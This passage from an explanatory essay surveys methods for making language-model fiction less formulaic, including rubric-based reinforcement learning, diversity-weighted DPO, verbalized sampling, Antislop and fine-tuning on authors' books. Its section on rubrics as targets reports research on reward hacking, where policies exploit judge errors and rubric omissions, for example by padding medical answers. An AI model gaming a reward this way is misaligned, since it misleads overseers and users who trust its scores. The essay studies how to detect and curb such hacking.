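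The researchers used the rubric to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on prompts derived from 1,388 published stories. Gemini 3 Flash scored the model's stories during training, and GPT-5.4 scored the finished model. Its overall rubric score, which can be negative, rose from 18.5 to 52.1.

More usefully, they report separate scores for particular faults. In the table, a higher number means a worse fault. The first four rows come from the training rubric and the rest from EQ-Bench Longform, a related benchmark with its own criteria.

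| Fault | Maximum | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language and templated transitions | 15 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| Summary in place of scenes | 15 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Over-explanation, repetition and moralising | 15 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Drift and padding | 20 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| Telling instead of showing | 20 | 13.9 | 9.4 |
| Unsurprising or uncreative | 20 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| Purple prose | 20 | 15.5 | 14.5 |
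| Forced poetry or metaphor | 20 | 17.4 | 16.3 |

This is the most direct evidence that a change to the reward can reduce formulaic writing, but each item covers several faults. Generic language fell by about 90%. Some of that drop may have been in templated transitions, but the score doesn't separate them from other stock phrases. The item that includes moralising fell by less than a fifth, and purple prose hardly changed. A model that stops writing "the journey had only just begun" could use a strained metaphor instead. The human raters noticed this kind of writing too, and one described a story as "telling dressed up as showing".

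Using a different judge for the final scores reduces the circularity, but the first four rows still measure how well the model learned the rubric it trained on. The two human annotators, who didn't know which model had written each piece, also preferred the trained model to the original. It won 67.5% of these comparisons, counting ties as half a win (95% interval 55% to 80%), and was about level with a model three times its size. So the overall improvement doesn't depend on AI judges. However, the larger model tended to score better for prose craft and for showing over telling, and the study had no item for sentimentality.

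### Putting a human story in the group

GRPO can't normally reinforce a plainer story that the policy never wrote, so Rajendhran and colleagues add a published story to each group of five model stories and train the policy to make that published story more probable as well.

Suppose the model's five stories receive rewards of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and the human story receives 0.60. The algorithm calculates the average (0.20) and standard deviation (about 0.0707) from the model's stories alone. The model's best story therefore has an advantage of (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.0707, or about 1.41. The human story's advantage is about 5.66 by the same calculation, but the algorithm multiplies it by a weight that rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. At full weight it is about 2.26, so training reinforces the human story more strongly than the model's best story.

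The average excludes the human story. Including it would raise the average to about 0.27, and the model's second-best story would then count as a failure.

The human story helps only if the judge scores it well. If it scored 0.10, its advantage would be negative, and training would push the policy away from it. This wasn't usually a problem with a small model whose own stories scored poorly, but it could be with a stronger policy, because GPT-5.4's stories averaged 72.4 on the rubric and the human stories averaged 68.7.

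In a matched run, training with the rubric but without human stories raised the score from 18.5 to 49.7, so the human stories account for only the last 2.4 points. They made a larger difference when prompts asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words, raising the score from 37.7 to 44.1. They also seemed to reduce generic language and predictability slightly further. Each version was trained only once, and the human raters did not compare the two, so the smaller differences could be chance.

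Training the same model to reproduce the same collection of human stories worked far worse. The model scored −60.6 and often wrote far more than the prompt asked for. Human examples alone are therefore not enough, at least for a model of this size trained on a mixture of 431 authors.

The researchers also tested the trained model for copying. When given a story's opening and the reasoning notes used in training, it reproduced the next 2,048 tokens exactly in 6% to 7% of cases. With only the prompt, it produced no long copied passages in 500 attempts, so copying is unlikely to explain its scores.

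### When the rubric becomes the target

A rubric is still a proxy, and Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues show how a policy can exploit one in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, so their numbers don't apply directly to fiction. Their design is useful because it separates the judge's errors in applying the rubric from omissions in the rubric itself.

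To detect wrong judgements, the researchers had three leading models from different companies check answers on the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. The share of these new successes that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

The most common grading mistake was to accept an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, a fiction rubric might require an old man's grief to be specific to him and visible in his actions. A judge that gives full credit because he weeps has overlooked the requirement that the grief be specific to him.

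The strong judge's results were more troubling. The three leading models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical prompts when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they compared answers without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

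Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because the rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. About 90% of the weight was on including facts, disclaimers or formatting, and less than 9% was on avoiding errors and other faults. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The researchers did not rebalance the rubrics to test this explanation.

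By contrast, more than half of the points in the rubric used by Rajendhran and colleagues are deductions, but an early version had a similar gap because it lacked an item for overwrought language. The researchers added one only after models trained on the positive criteria had begun to write purple prose. If a rubric rewards sensory detail and a distinctive voice but does not penalize excess, a policy can keep increasing both.

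Deducting points for faults can reward a text for attempting very little. The researchers found that short stories could earn inflated scores because they gave the judge fewer sentences to criticise, so they scaled the reward by length. EQ-Bench Longform's standard formula had a related problem, scoring the badly failed imitation model at 41.9 and the original model at 32.2. The failed model's prose was repetitive but contained few forced metaphors, and the formula gave their absence five times the usual weight. When the researchers weighted all the criteria equally, the failed model scored 26.0 and the original 42.6.

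Some newer methods try to make the rubric harder to exploit. The method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random at every training step, so the rubric keeps changing as the policy optimises against it. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing the rubric before training starts. Neither method can penalise a fault that nobody has thought to include in the rubric.

Another option is to stop training at the right time. Mahmoud and colleagues had each policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubric. As a policy learns the rubric's criteria, this gap should narrow. In all four main runs, the measure closely followed the scores from the three leading models, and with the weak judge it stopped improving at about the same time as those scores. It might also show, with little compute, when to stop training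 on stories, but it would miss faults that the rubric omits.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave an AI judge known biases so that they could tell when a policy began to exploit them. The same design would suit sentimental fiction. A researcher could make a story judge slightly favor stories with tears, then measure how soon the policy began to exploit this bias and which remedies slowed the exploitation.

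### Rewarding stories for being different

None of the graders described so far rewards a story for differing from the policy's other stories. In their 2025 paper *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, John Joon Young Chung and colleagues adapted DPO to encourage such differences. They weighted each preference pair by how much its preferred story differed from the other stories for the same prompt.

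Readers might prefer each of two piano-tuner stories to its rival. One story resembles most of the other entries, and the other is told through repair invoices. Ordinary DPO treats the two preferences equally, whereas this method makes the policy learn more from the invoice story. An unusual story must still win its comparison, so the method doesn't reward strangeness alone.

The researchers' best model, with 8 billion parameters, matched a collection of human stories in diversity and was similar in quality to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. A human evaluation supported their automatic measurements. Their approach addresses mode collapse more directly than a better quality score could.

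However, the weight depends only on stories written for the same prompt. A policy could write a comic, a bleak and an experimental version for every prompt and still end most of its comic versions in the same way. Two stories can also differ greatly in setting and vocabulary while both containing a sudden change of heart. The trial therefore shows that the writing became more varied, but not that it became less sentimental or used fewer formulaic transitions.

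### Changing what a finished model writes

Users can't retrain most commercial models, but they can change how they sample from them. Zhang and colleagues, who put forward the theory of typicality bias, propose a method called verbalized sampling, in which a user asks for several stories at once, with a probability for each, and picks one. They reason that asking for one story produces the most typical answer, while asking for a set with probabilities produces more of the range that the model learned before post-training.

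In their tests on creative writing, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking directly. More capable models benefited more, which may explain why a related instruction failed with Nik Khah and Bahreini's small model. As with the diversity-weighted training, the measured gain is in variety, and stories that differ from one another may still each contain stock emotions.

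Antislop, which Samuel Paech and colleagues introduced in 2025, targets stock phrases. It compares a model's writing with human text to find phrases that the model overuses, some of which it uses more than 1,000 times as often as people do. One version runs while the model is writing, and when a banned phrase appears, it goes back to where the phrase began and makes the model continue differently. Another version retrains the model to avoid the word that would begin or continue such a phrase, while changing as little else as possible.

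The retrained models used about 90% fewer of the targeted phrases without losing quality on the researchers' tests. Ordinary DPO removed fewer phrases and made the writing worse. A program can count the phrases, so measuring the reduction doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but it shows only that the listed phrases became rarer. A ban on "tears filled his eyes" could remove those words from the piano-tuner story, but the old man might still weep in other words. The time skip and the change of heart would remain unless the model wrote a different plot.

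### Training on an author's books

A developer can also train a model without a grader. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty and his co-authors compared passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Writers with graduate training in creative writing wrote some of the passages, and AI models wrote the rest. The models first worked from instructions and examples in a prompt. The researchers then trained versions of ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works. Each version learned to continue one author's prose, without a reward model scoring the result.

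In a blind comparison, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages to those from prompted models. The odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and a lower number favours the human writer. After the models had trained on an author's books, experts leaned towards the AI passages, with a ratio of 1.87. The odds ratio for faithfulness to the author's style rose from 0.16 to 8.16.

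Unlike the experts, lay readers gave mixed verdicts on the prompted models, but they too moved towards the AI passages after the training. The change among experts is more informative, because lay readers in other studies had often already liked ordinary machine prose.

The researchers' analysis links the reversal to the loss of recognisable machine habits, including frequent clichés. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of those from the retrained models. The experts may therefore have changed their minds partly because they no longer recognised the writing as a machine's. That would still be an improvement for readers who find those habits tiresome, but it would not show that the passages had more substance.

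Only this study, Antislop and the fault scores from Rajendhran and colleagues measured a drop in something close to formulaic writing. The methods of Chung and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues increased variety. The trials of expert edits, the improved judge and the constraint check mainly showed higher overall scores or preferences. No trial separately measured sentimental endings or unneeded time skips.

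The evidence for training on one author's books is also narrower than the expert verdict might suggest. A 450-word passage may not need an ending, and it leaves little room for a transition between scenes. The small model that imitated 1,388 complete stories failed badly, but it also differed in size and story length, and it had hundreds of authors to imitate. Asking the single-author models for complete stories on many unrelated prompts would show whether they keep their advantage, and whether each has only replaced the usual machine habits with a smaller set of its author's habits.
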